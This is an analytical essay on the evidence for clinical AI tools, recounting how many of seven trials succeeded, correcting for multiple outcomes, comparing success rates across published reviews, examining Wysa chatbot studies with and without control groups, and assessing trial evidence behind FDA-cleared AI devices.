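Pooled results are more modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis, published in November 2026, of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. Depression was 0.21 standard deviations lower with the chatbots (interval 0.02 to 0.41), or about one point on the PHQ-9 if scores vary as much as they did in the IntelliCare trial. A more cautious statistical method widened the interval to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not significant. Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a larger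 effect on depression, 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62), but almost none on anxiety, 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15). The three-point improvement in anxiety in the Wysa trial looks unusually large by comparison.

In the meta-analysis that Yesil describes, 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few followed people for more than three months, and most reported little about safety. The trials also don't settle whether generative chatbots work better than scripted ones, because few studies have compared the two directly, as Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*.

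## How many trials met their primary outcome, and what those outcomes measured

Yan counts three of the seven trials as having a statistically significant primary outcome: those of the insulin assistant, the Wysa chatbot and the bone-age software. Yan gives no rule for counting a trial with five primary outcomes, a trial that only had to show that a program is no worse than a therapist, or an article that covers only the people who got the software. Five of the seven trials succeeded by the test that each team set for itself.

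### Recounting the seven trials

| Trial | Primary outcome | Published result | Success in Yan's count? | Met its own test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin voice assistant | Time to optimal dose (the "key" outcome) and four others | 15 days against more than 56 (p = 0.006); two of the other four significant | Yes | Yes |
| Eye clinic in Bangladesh | Completed visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour | 1.59 against 1.14 (p < 0.001) | No | Yes |
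| Bone-age software | Average error against a panel of radiologists | 5.36 months against 5.95 (p = 0.04) | Yes | Yes |
| Back pain program | Disability score no more than two points worse than with therapy | 0.72 points better (2.06 better to 0.62 worse) | No | Yes |
| Wysa chatbot | Depression, anxiety and stress, none singled out | Depression and anxiety p < 0.001, stress p = 0.16 | Yes | Yes, on two of three |
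| Lumen voice coach | Activity in two brain regions; depression and anxiety symptoms | Every confidence interval includes zero | No | No significant difference |
| IntelliCare app recommendations | How long people kept using the apps | 88.6% against 85.5% still active at week 7 (p = 0.06) | No | No |

The eye clinic trial is the clearest omission from Yan's list of successes. Abramoff and colleagues state that it met its prespecified primary outcome, and their other analyses support this. The gain was 0.45 visits an hour (p = 0.0002) in a regression that allowed for similarity between neighbouring clinic days, and 0.46 after adjusting for patients' age and sex, the day of the week and the program's findings. Yan doesn't explain the omission. The reason may be that visits per hour reveal little about patients' health, but the same is true of agreement with a panel of radiologists, the outcome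 in the bone-age trial, which Yan counts as a success.

The back pain trial passed a test of non-inferiority, but Yan's count does not reflect this. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 published trials and listed this one among five that showed non-inferiority. Its p-value against the non-inferiority margin was below 0.001, so the result is also literally "statistically significant".

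For the voice coach, Yan cites a secondary analysis with no comparison group, so it can't show whether the coach worked. It isn't a separate trial, and Han and colleagues left secondary studies out of their review, as did Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022) in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*. The original trial still belongs in the count, with the result from its main report, which found no significant difference. It was a pilot with 63 people, so someone who thinks a pilot can't fail by finding no significant difference would drop it and count five successes out of six.

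The IntelliCare trial would count as a sixth success if depression were its primary outcome (p = 0.04), although neither group ended up clearly better.

The number of successes therefore varies a good deal with the rule:

| Rule for a success | Successes | Trials that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's list | 3 | Insulin, Wysa, bone age |
| Every primary outcome shows a significant difference | 2 | Eye clinic, bone age |
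| At least one primary outcome shows a significant difference | 4 | Insulin, Wysa, bone age, eye clinic |
| The trial met its own test | 5 | The same four and back pain |
| The trial met its own test with p below 0.01 | 4 | Insulin, Wysa, eye clinic, back pain |
| The trial met its own test on patients' symptoms or blood sugar | 3 | Insulin, Wysa, back pain |

The fairest way to judge a single trial is by whether it met its primary outcome, because the team chose the sample size and analysis with that outcome in mind. This is also the easiest standard to meet by choosing an unambitious outcome, so the later part of this section looks at what the outcomes measured.

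### What the registry records add

Registry dates help to show whether a team named its primary outcome before seeing the data. According to Syfrah's copies of the records, the bone-age team submitted its record in May 2018, two months before the first examination, and the eye clinic team submitted its record four months before the first clinic day. The insulin team first submitted its record on 5 October 2021, more than six months after the first participant enrolled on 24 March.

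The insulin record and the article list the same five primary outcomes, but the record can't show that the team chose them before any results came in. The trial was open-label, so the researchers could see from their web portal how participants were doing. There is no sign that they changed anything. Time to the optimal dose is an obvious primary outcome for a program that adjusts doses, and it is closely related to the share of people who reached their target blood sugar, which the team used to set the sample size. Oddly, both the record and the article list that share as a secondary outcome.

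The two accounts of the insulin trial differ in smaller ways. According to the record, the comparison group's speaker reminded people to take their medication, whereas Nayak and colleagues write that it reminded them to fill in their log. A reminder to take insulin would have made it harder to show a benefit over the comparison group. On the attitude questionnaires, a higher score means a more favourable attitude to health technology according to the record, but in the article 0 stands for "strongly agree" and 4 for "strongly disagree". Both can be right only if the items were worded against technology. Neither attitude score differed significantly between the groups, so this doesn't affect the count, but it makes the difference that came close to significance (p = 0.06) hard to interpret.

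Both of the eye clinic trial's registered primary outcomes were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001 and 0.004. They remained significant when the usual threshold of 0.05 was halved to 0.025 to allow for two tests.

The bone-age trial has one primary outcome and the weakest result of the five successes. Stanford University planned to compare the groups with a t-test, which tests for a difference between two averages. It stated a sample size of 1,600 examinations, which matches neither the enrolment in the record nor the number in the article. A difference of 0.59 months with a p-value of 0.04 implies a confidence interval from about 0.03 to 1.15 months. The low end is less than one day, so including a modestly different set of examinations could have made the result non-significant.

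### Five primary outcomes and one false positive

Some teams name five primary outcomes and count any significant one as a success. If the program does nothing and the five tests are independent, each at the 5% level, this raises the risk of a false success from 5% to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

Nayak and colleagues tested each of their five outcomes at the 5% level and describe no correction for multiple tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be at most 0.01. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

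| Outcome | p-value | Significant after Bonferroni? | Holm's threshold | Significant after Holm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to optimal dose | 0.006 | Yes | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Insulin adherence | 0.012 | No | 0.0125 | Yes, barely |
| Diabetes distress | 0.03 | No | 0.0167 | No |
| Attitudes to health technology | 0.06 | No | 0.0250 | No |
| Attitudes to taking medicines | 0.46 | No | 0.0500 | No |

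The article rounds the p-value for adherence to 0.01. Its averages and standard deviations give 0.012, and whether the outcome passes depends on that extra digit. The result for distress, which the article presents as one of the program's benefits, fails under both methods.

The key outcome still holds under both, so the insulin trial remains a success. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If the program did nothing and the five tests were independent, three or more would be significant in only about one in 900 trials. But the same 32 people supplied all five outcomes, so the tests weren't independent, and several false positives at once are more likely than that. The missing log entries are still a better reason to doubt the insulin trial than the number of outcomes.

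The other four successes need no correction or easily survive one.

If none of the seven programs had any effect and each trial tested one outcome, there would be a 30% chance of at least one significant result but only a 0.4% chance of three or more. Even Yan's low count is therefore more than luck would normally produce.

### How little seven trials reveal about a success rate

Yan draws a general conclusion about AI systems from the count, but it covers only seven trials. An exact confidence interval for a success rate contains every true rate that could reasonably have produced the observed count.

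| Successes out of seven | Share | Exact 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Yan's count) | 43% | 10% to 82% |
| 4 (with the eye clinic) | 57% | 18% to 90% |
| 5 (with the back pain program too) | 71% | 29% to 96% |

Yan's count of three successes in seven trials is compatible with a field where nearly all trials fail and with one where most succeed. If only 10% of AI trials succeeded, a set of seven would contain three or more successes about one time in 40, and if 82% succeeded, it would contain three or fewer about equally often. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points on either side would take about 100 trials.

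These intervals also assume a random sample, but the seven trials are not one. For example, all seven have a journal article, whereas most studies with posted results in He and colleagues' sample did not.

The share of trials that succeed also differs from the share of tools that work. If 60% of tools work and every trial has 80% power, 48% of trials will find a real benefit and another 2% will be false positives. Half the trials then succeed, although 60% of the tools work. The gap would be wider with smaller trials.

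### Success rates in reviews of published trials

Reviews that cover more trials have found much higher success rates than Yan did. Lam and colleagues searched five databases up to July 2021 for randomised trials that compared care with and without an AI tool. They found 39, 38 of them published since 2017. Han and colleagues searched up to November 2023 and included only trials in which non-linear models, such as neural networks and decision trees, formed part of a clinical team's care.

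| Review | Trials | Favourable result on the primary outcome | Exact 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues, all specialties | 39 | 30 (77%) | 61% to 89% |
| Han and colleagues, all specialties | 86 | 70 (81%) | 72% to 89% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, insulin only | 7 | 2 (29%) | 4% to 71% |

Han and colleagues count a trial as favourable if it found a significant improvement or showed non-inferiority. Of the 81 trials that aimed for an improvement, 65 found one, and all five non-inferiority trials succeeded, for an overall success rate of 81%. By the same rule, five of Yan's seven trials (71%) succeeded. Much of the gap between Yan's low figure and the reviews' higher ones therefore comes from different rules, and the rest could easily be chance with only seven trials. The comparison isn't exact, because Han and colleagues would probably have excluded some of the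 seven, such as the trial of Wysa, which people used without a clinical team.

At least six trials appear in both general reviews, so neither review is independent confirmation of the other. The shared trials include those of an insulin pump system, a warning system for low blood pressure during surgery and a program that recognises seizures in newborn babies.

Newer reviews tend to cover one field or one kind of AI, and their results can be quite different. In the 2026 review of insulin systems by Rodrigues and colleagues, only two of seven results were favourable, those for the voice assistant and the hospital dosing program. The interval for that proportion ends just below the one for Han's review. But several of the other systems were tested against a working device, which is a harder test than most trials in the older reviews faced. The success rate of around 80% describes trials that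 journals had published by late 2023, and it is not a safe estimate for a new insulin calculator.

### Why published success rates may be too high

Teams may be slower to write up failed trials, and journals may be less willing to publish them. Han and colleagues consider this publication bias a substantial threat to their result. They cite a review that found 627 trials of AI technology on ClinicalTrials.gov but could readily identify only nine (1%) as published.

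That 1% is probably too low, since it depends on how easily a reader can find the article from the record. Maru and colleagues found journal articles within three years for 31% of the randomised AI trials that finished before 2021. If the same share applied to Han's trials, the 86 articles would represent about 277 completed trials. If none of the unpublished trials succeeded, the 70 successes among the published ones would make the true success rate 25%. If the unpublished trials succeeded as often as the published ones, it would be 81%. The true rate is presumably between the two, but neither review contains the information needed to narrow the range.

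Choosing the primary outcome after the fact can also raise the success rate. Sixteen of Han's trials had an unfavourable primary outcome, and eight of those reported a significant improvement on a secondary one. If those eight teams had presented the secondary outcome as the primary one, the success rate would have been 91%. Han and colleagues don't report checking the articles against the trials' registry records, so some of the 70 successes may rest on primary outcomes chosen after the fact.

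A Chinese trial in Lam's review drew a positive conclusion although it did not meet its primary outcome. It tested a program that advised doctors on treating high blood pressure. Neither blood pressure nor the cost of the disease across all patients differed significantly between the groups. Among patients in the surgical department, however, the cost was about 46,000 yuan with the program and 64,000 without it. The paper concludes that the program changed prescriptions and reduced medical expenses among patients with hypertension. Lam and colleagues rightly count the trial as negative.

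Small trials that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect. Of the 39 trials in Lam's review, 11 had fewer than 100 participants and 23 were single-centre trials. If the small trials that missed significance stayed unpublished, the published ones would overstate both how often AI tools work and how well.

The cluster of similar gastroenterology trials in Han's review did not inflate its overall rate of favourable results. Gastroenterology supplied 37 of the 86 trials, and Wuhan University and three companies (Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm) ran 24 of those. Results were favourable in 29 of the 37 gastroenterology trials (78%), compared with 41 of the other 49 (84%).

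### What the outcomes measured

A primary outcome can belong to one of four classes, and they differ in how close they come to a patient's health:

- **Accuracy:** whether the software, or a clinician using it, finds the disease or gets the right answer.
- **Process:** how care is delivered, for example the number of visits per hour, the time to the right treatment or whether people take their medicines.
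- **Symptoms and test values:** how people feel and function, and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.
- **Illness and death:** events such as a cancer, a heart attack or a death.

Lam and colleagues list the primary outcome of every trial in their review, so the outcome classes can be compared with those of the seven trials. Some classifications are debatable. For example, length of hospital stay counts as a process outcome here, although sicker people stay longer.

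| Class | Lam's 39 trials | The seven trials |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18 (46%) | Bone age |
| Process | 11 (28%) | Eye clinic, IntelliCare |
| Symptoms and test values | 10 (26%) | Insulin, back pain, Wysa, Lumen |
| Illness and death | 0 | None |

None of these 46 trials had illness or death as its primary outcome. Han's review uses different categories, but its proportions look similar. Diagnostic performance was the primary outcome in 46 of its 86 trials (53%).

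| Primary outcome in Han's review | Trials | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 (76%) |
| Care management | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Patient behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Clinical decision-making | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Trials with accuracy as their primary outcome had the lowest success rate, at 76% compared with 88% for all other trials. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the figures don't support the idea that the high overall success rate comes from easy accuracy tests.

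#### Accuracy

Most of the accuracy trials in Lam's review measured how many polyps or adenomas doctors found, or missed, during a colonoscopy. Han and colleagues cite a review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase the number of advanced adenomas they found, which are the most likely to become cancer.

Lam and colleagues classed the outcomes of 27 of their 39 trials as clinically relevant, meaning that they could lead to further tests, a change of treatment, a hospital or intensive care admission, or an effect on survival. Nineteen of the 27 met this definition only because the result could lead to further tests. AI did better than the comparison group in 21 of the 27 trials with a relevant outcome (78%), similar to the 9 of 12 trials without one (75%).

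#### Process

Process outcomes are often useful to hospital managers and quick to measure, but they can mislead. A 2017 American trial in Lam's review tested a program that warns of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with length of hospital stay as the primary outcome. The average stay was 10.3 days with the program and 13.0 without it. Lam and colleagues point out that patients who die early also have short stays, so a program that led to more deaths could look efficient. That explanation is unlikely here because fewer patients died in the program's group.

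AI can also improve one outcome and worsen another. Of Han's 86 trials, 52 reported how long the work took. Time fell significantly in 18, rose significantly in 13 and did not change significantly in 21. All five radiology trials and all three ophthalmology trials that measured time found that AI saved time. In gastroenterology, procedures took longer with AI in 12 of 32 trials and less time in two. A longer colonoscopy may be worthwhile if it finds more adenomas, but a count of trials that met their primary outcome doesn't include the added time.

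#### Symptoms and test values

Four of the seven trials measured how patients felt or their blood sugar, outcomes closer to what patients care about than accuracy or visits per hour. Most of Lam's ten trials in this class measured test values, such as blood pressure or the share of time that blood sugar stayed in range. Four measured symptoms or abilities: pain, depression, arm movement after a stroke, and social skills in autistic children.

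Yan points out that if a treatment's effect varies from person to person, a trial with enough participants can find a significant average benefit even though the treatment helps 51% of people and harms 49%. The back pain team reported the share of people who improved by a meaningful amount, which is more informative than the average. But this share doesn't show which individuals improved because of the program, since some would have improved anyway.

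#### Illness and death

The only figures on deaths that Lam and colleagues list come from the sepsis trial, where in-hospital mortality was a secondary outcome. It was 9.0% with the program and 21.3% without it. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the trial was small and took place in only two units, and because a warning that more than halved deaths would be one of the most effective interventions in intensive care.

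Trials with primary outcomes of this kind have since become more common. Results were favourable for mammography in Sweden and the ECG alert in Taiwan, but not for AI Consult in Kenya.

Such trials are rare mainly because they have to be large. A trial needs about 24,000 patients to have 80% power to detect a fall in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%, the difference the Taiwanese team found. With the same power, it needs about 700 to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of patients found to have an adenoma. The median trial in Han's review analysed 359 patients.

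## Studies without a comparison group and trials with a weak one

Yan excluded six of the 13 studies before counting successes. Yan calls them single-arm trials, but applies the term to any study without a control group or without random assignment, even one with two groups if doctors chose who went into each. None of the six could reliably separate the tool's effect from what would have happened without it.

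Randomised trials can have a milder form of the same problem if the comparison group gets nothing at all.

### How common these studies are

*Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Clinical Trials in the Field of Healthcare* covers the 742 interventional AI studies registered up to March 2022. Of these, 269 (36%) gave everyone the same intervention and 391 (53%) were randomised. Most of the remaining 80 or so had several groups or stages but no random assignment. Nobody was masked in 477 of the 742 (64%).

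Newer counts give only the share of studies that were not randomised.

| Count | Interventional AI studies | Not randomised |
|---|---|---|
| *Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Clinical Trials* | 742, registered up to March 2022 | 47% |
| Maru and colleagues (2025) | 357, completed 2010–2023 | 43% |
| Rokach | about 4,300, registered up to April 2026 | 40% |
| Yan | 13, completed with posted results | 46% |

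The share may be falling, but the counts are hard to compare because each team defined AI studies differently, and Maru and colleagues included trials that used AI only as a research method. Yan's share, six out of 13, is similar to those in the larger counts.

Many of these registered studies do not appear in journals. Maru and colleagues found an article within three years for 25% of completed randomised trials and 12% of completed non-randomised ones.

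### What an improvement without a comparison group can consist of

Wysa, the scripted chatbot in one of Yan's seven trials, shows the difference a comparison group makes, because researchers have studied it with and without one. Meheli, Sinha and Kadaba (2022), in *Understanding People With Chronic Pain*, searched users' messages for words such as "migraine" and "back pain" and identified 2,194 people with chronic pain. Of these, 69 had filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire at least twice in the year and had at least mild symptoms at the start. Their average score fell by 3.19 points, from 13.22 to 10.03 (p < 0.001). Anxiety scores fell by almost as much in 57 users.

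A fall of three points is large enough for a patient to notice. The p-value shows that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but it can't show that Wysa caused it, because at least four other things could have contributed.

One possible explanation for improvement is natural recovery, since many spells of depression lift within months and pain flares settle. Meheli and colleagues compared each person's first questionnaire with their last one in a 12-month period, which in some cases may have left plenty of time for such recovery.

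Another is regression to the mean. People are more likely to open a mental health app in a bad week, so their next score will probably be better even if the app does nothing. The size of this effect follows from a short formula:

expected second score = m + r × (first score − m)

Here m is the average score in the population the users come from, and r is the correlation between scores taken at two different times. If r is 1, people who score high now will score just as high later, and if r is 0, their current scores don't help predict their later ones. Suppose that people with chronic pain who use the app average 8 in an ordinary week. The 69 users' average starting score was 5.22 points above that.

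| Correlation between the two scores (r) | Expected second score | Fall without any effect of the app |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.18 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 11.13 | 2.09 |
| 0.4 | 10.09 | 3.13 |

Nobody knows the values of m and r for these users. If their ordinary average is close to 13, regression to the mean explains almost none of the fall. But scores in other trials suggest that regression to the mean does occur. In the Lumen trial, which admitted only people who scored above a threshold, depression scores fell by 2.4 points between enrolment and the first coaching session. In the Therabot trial, which also required people to have symptoms, the waiting list's scores fell by 2.6 points in four weeks. In the Canadian Wysa trial, people did not need to be depressed to take part, and the untreated group's average fell by only 0.3.

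Users of an app may also be getting other care. Leo, Schuelke and colleagues (2022), in *A Digital Mental Health Intervention in an Orthopedic Setting*, gave a version of Wysa that included text sessions with human coaches to 61 patients of an American orthopaedic clinic who had symptoms of depression or anxiety. Two months later, the patients' average score for physical function had improved by 3.6 points, more than the 2.2 the team considered meaningful. But patients who hardly used the app improved as much as those who used it often (p = 0.99), so the clinic's treatment or natural healing explains the improvement better than the chatbot does.

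Finally, the people who answer the second questionnaire are not a random selection of those who answered the first. If 50 users improve by four points over two months and another 50 get worse by two, the average improvement across all 100 is one point. But if 40 of the improvers and only 10 of the others answer again, the average improvement among those 50 people is 2.8 points. Dropout can also make an app look worse than it is, if people stop using it because they feel better. In the study by Meheli and colleagues, the depression analysis included only 3% of the users with chronic pain, so there was a lot of room for bias in either direction.

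Meheli and colleagues acknowledge that their design rules out conclusions about cause and name regression to the mean as a risk. They still conclude that Wysa can provide effective support. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes Wysa.

#### Comparing heavy users with light users

Researchers without a comparison group sometimes try to create one from their own participants. Leo and colleagues split theirs at the median of 18 interactions with the app. Anxiety improved by 4.2 points more in heavy users than in light users (confidence interval 0.2 to 8.1, p = 0.04). The differences in depression and in how much pain interfered with daily life also favoured heavy users but were not significant.

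This comparison removes improvements that everyone shared, such as the gain in physical function. But participants chose how much to use the app. People with more energy, more free time or a milder illness may use it more and also recover faster, while people who are getting worse may give up on it. Leo and colleagues call for a randomised trial.

### Wysa among patients waiting for NHS therapy

Patients in England often wait for a place in Talking Therapies, the health service's programme for common mental health problems. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, tested whether the chatbot Wysa helps people during the wait. They recruited patients from three services of one London NHS trust and assigned two to Wysa for every one assigned to a waiting list. The primary outcome was the change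 in score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, over 12 weeks. They excluded people with suicidal thoughts or a score above 15 on either the PHQ-9 or the anxiety questionnaire.

The team calculated that it needed 393 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and aimed for 480 to allow for dropout, but it randomised 76. Late approvals and a fixed end to the funding cut recruitment from seven months to four and a half, and many patients started therapy too quickly to be eligible. The team screened 2,161 patients and invited 625, of whom 99 agreed to take part. After randomisation, it lost touch with 30 of the 76, which left 46 for the analysis.

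| | Wysa (30 people) | Waiting list (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) at start | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| Depression after 12 weeks | 9.28 | 8.41 |
| Fall in depression score | 2.62 | 2.59 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) at start | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| Anxiety after 12 weeks | 8.98 | 8.19 |
| Fall in anxiety score | 2.32 | 3.71 |
| Therapy sessions during the trial | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Days on the waiting list | 87 | 43 |

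If the researchers had followed only the Wysa group, they would have reported a 2.62-point improvement in depression, close to the 3.19 points in the 2022 study. The comparison group improved by almost the same amount without the app.

The label "waiting list" is misleading because people in both groups averaged nearly six therapy sessions during the 12 weeks. The trial therefore tested Wysa mostly as an addition to therapy. This was a much harder test than in the Canadian trial, which excluded anyone in treatment and gave its comparison group only questionnaires.

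#### What 46 people can and cannot rule out

After adjustment for starting scores, depression was 0.28 points worse in the Wysa group, with a confidence interval from 2.82 points better to 3.37 points worse. That range includes a useful benefit and a harm of the same size. Judging by the width of the interval, the trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true two-point benefit, and the benefit would have had to exceed four points for that chance to reach 80%. The interval also includes most of the range of benefit that the Canadian trial suggests, roughly 2.3 to 3.1 points. Meinert and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that Wysa treats depression "in this study", and add that the small sample may be the reason. That conclusion is fair, but the trial is not evidence that Wysa has no effect.

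The 30 missing people add to the uncertainty. Two people were assigned to Wysa for each one on the waiting list, so the groups must have started with about 51 and 25 people, and both lost more than a third. The statistician advised against estimating the missing scores in such a small sample, so the team left them out. Among those who remained, people in the Wysa group had waited twice as long, and therapists had placed seven of the 30 in the severe or very severe categories, compared with none of the 16 on the waiting list. These differences may have made the Wysa group harder to treat, which could hide a benefit from the app. Adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity, waiting time and number of sessions hardly changed the estimate (0.22 points worse), but adjustment can't correct for every difference between the groups.

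Also, 12 of the 30 people in the Wysa group never used the app. If Wysa lowered scores by two points among people who used it and did nothing for the others, the average benefit would be only 1.2 points, which is what a health service would get by offering the app to everyone on a waiting list. The four people interviewed all found the chatbot's conversation limited and repetitive, though they liked having some support while they waited.

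The trial recorded some safety information that the Canadian one did not. Four people used the app's function for calling for help, and the software flagged suicidal language from a fifth. The researchers found no adverse events in the patients' notes, but the notes would contain only what patients reported to the service or a crisis team.

Meinert and colleagues suggest that a randomised trial may not be ideal for assessing digital tools, which change quickly and need evidence from large numbers of people. But most of the difficulties in their trial came from late approvals, a funding deadline and a shortage of eligible patients. A study without a comparison group would have been easier to finish, but it would have made Wysa seem responsible for an improvement that also happened without it. Randomising people inside the app might be cheaper. Wysa's maker could offer a feature to a random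 half of new users and send all of them the same questionnaire, although many would not answer it.

The three Wysa studies covered different groups of people. The 2022 users had found the app themselves and kept using it, the Canadians had arthritis or diabetes and mostly mild symptoms, and the Londoners had asked for therapy and were getting it. Wysa may well help people who have no other support but add little for people already in therapy. Neither randomised trial can establish this, because the London trial was too small and the Canadian one did not test whether the content mattered.

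### When one group is enough

A study that measures accuracy doesn't need a comparison group. The FDA relied on such a study when it first authorised an AI system that makes a diagnosis without a clinician. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, in which researchers tested IDx-DR, the eye-exam program later used in Bangladesh and Baltimore, on 900 patients in primary care offices. The program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it could grade the images of 96.1% of patients.

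The researchers wanted to know whether the program's answer for each patient was correct, so they needed a trustworthy answer for the same patient, called a reference standard. A second group of patients who did not get the program would not have helped answer this question. Natural recovery and regression to the mean don't affect the comparison, because both answers come from assessing the same eyes at about the same time.

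Accuracy studies have their own weak points. If experts set the reference standard, the result depends on who they are and how they settle disagreements. Kim and colleagues describe research in which the same answer from a program could count as right or wrong, depending on how the experts reached their verdict. The result also depends on the patients. The next table applies the program's accuracy to two invented groups of 1,000 people.

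| | 20% have eye disease | 5% have eye disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the program catches | 174 | 44 |
| Cases it misses | 26 | 6 |
| False alarms | 74 | 88 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 70% | 33% |

An accurate program can therefore produce mostly false alarms where the disease is rare, as roughly happened among the young people in Baltimore. Accuracy alone also can't show whether more people get their eyes examined or whether fewer go blind. It took a randomised trial to answer the first question, and no trial has yet answered the second.

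An accuracy study can also be enough to reject a tool without a randomised trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning program used at more than half of US hospitals. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A program that misses that many cases is unlikely to save many lives.

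Single-arm studies can also show whether a larger trial is practical, which was the main aim of Leo and colleagues' study. They found that 61 of the 208 patients they approached agreed to take part (29%), 51 of the 61 answered the final questionnaire, and 44 used one of the app's tools at least once. A team planning a randomised trial needs such figures. The London team would have benefited from them, since it recommends checking how many eligible patients a site has.

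### What stands behind FDA-cleared devices

IDx-DR came to market through the FDA's De Novo pathway, which requires the maker of a new kind of device to show that it is safe and effective. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) pathway instead. Their makers don't have to run a new trial on patients and only need to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may have got there in the same way.

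Abulibdeh and colleagues listed every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and looked for trials of each one.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a journal article | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred primary outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

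Patient-centred outcomes here include death, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life and the ability to manage daily tasks. Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another indirect measure as their primary outcome, and three had a process outcome. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. The team classed 62% as observational, so at most 13 were randomised. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, and only three of those had a registered trial.

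The true number is almost certainly higher than the three the search found. Abulibdeh and colleagues took tr
registration numbers from the FDA's public summary of each device. They also searched for articles by device name, but only those that mentioned outcomes such as death or readmission. A company writes its summary when it applies for clearance, so the summary would normally leave out any trial that starts afterwards. For example, the randomised trials of the eye-exam program in Bangladesh and Baltimore both began years after its authorisation in 2018. The team acknowledges that it may have undercounted, since some summaries were not available in full and companies don't publish all their studies. But even if the search found only one in ten of the devices tested on patient-centred outcomes, the true share would still be about 2%.

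*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes an older review that found a similar pattern using a different method. The review covered 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. No clinical performance study existed for 24% of them. Of the studies that companies did carry out, 8% followed patients forward in time and 2% were randomised trials. The same article reports that devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This association doesn't show that validation prevents recalls, because careful companies may both test more and make fewer mistakes.

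How serious this is depends on what the devices do. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber on a scan may only need to be accurate, provided doctors already know how to use the measurement. A trial on patients' health would be slow and expensive, and would mostly test whether measuring the heart is useful. The case for a trial is much stronger when a device changes who gets a second look or an operation, as the Swedish mammography program did. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not classify all the devices by risk or by how independently they act, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the 1,357 belong in each group. They also didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, which often reach the market with little evidence too.

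They propose requiring companies to test a device first on varied existing data, then on at least 500 patients in ordinary care, and after clearance on at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with patient-centred outcomes. A trial of 2,000 patients would be plenty for symptom scores but far too small for deaths, since detecting a benefit as large as that of the Taiwanese ECG alert takes about 24,000.

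### What each comparison group can show

A controlled trial's result depends on what the comparison group gets. Suppose depression scores fall by an average of 6 points among users of a therapy chatbot. The table uses made-up falls in score to show how this hypothetical chatbot might fare against five comparison groups. The trial sizes assume an 80% chance of detecting a difference and scores with a standard deviation of 6 points.

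| Comparison group | Its own fall in score | Chatbot's advantage | People needed | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 2.5 | 3.5 | 90 | Is the chatbot better than waiting? |
| Usual care | 3.5 | 2.5 | 180 | Would patients do better if the clinic offered it? |
| Same attention without AI, such as a friendly daily message | 4.5 | 1.5 | 500 | Does the content matter? |
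| Same exercises in a fixed order, without AI | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4,500 | What does the AI add? |
| Best existing treatment, such as a therapist | 6.5 | −0.5 | 500, with a two-point non-inferiority margin | Could it replace a therapist? |

The waiting list is the weakest comparison. It accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, but not for the effects of attention and hope. It may even keep people from improving, since someone who will get the app in eight weeks has a reason not to look for help elsewhere. It is also the cheapest comparison, because the expected difference between groups is large and the trial can be small, which gives teams with small budgets a strong incentive to choose it.

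Trials that compare a program with the best existing treatment usually test for non-inferiority rather than superiority, because a program that falls slightly short of a therapist can still be worth having where therapists are scarce. These trials also depend on the existing treatment working in the trial, as the back pain trial showed.

Trials of real chatbots follow roughly the pattern in the invented table.

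| Program | Comparison group | Program's advantage on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 3.5 points |
| Wysa, Canadians with arthritis or diabetes | Questionnaires only | about 2.3 to 3.1 points |
| Chatbot for maternal health | A children's book every month | 0.2 points |
| Generative therapy chatbot | ChatGPT | 0.2 points |
| Wysa, London patients | Waiting list, with therapy sessions | −0.3 points |

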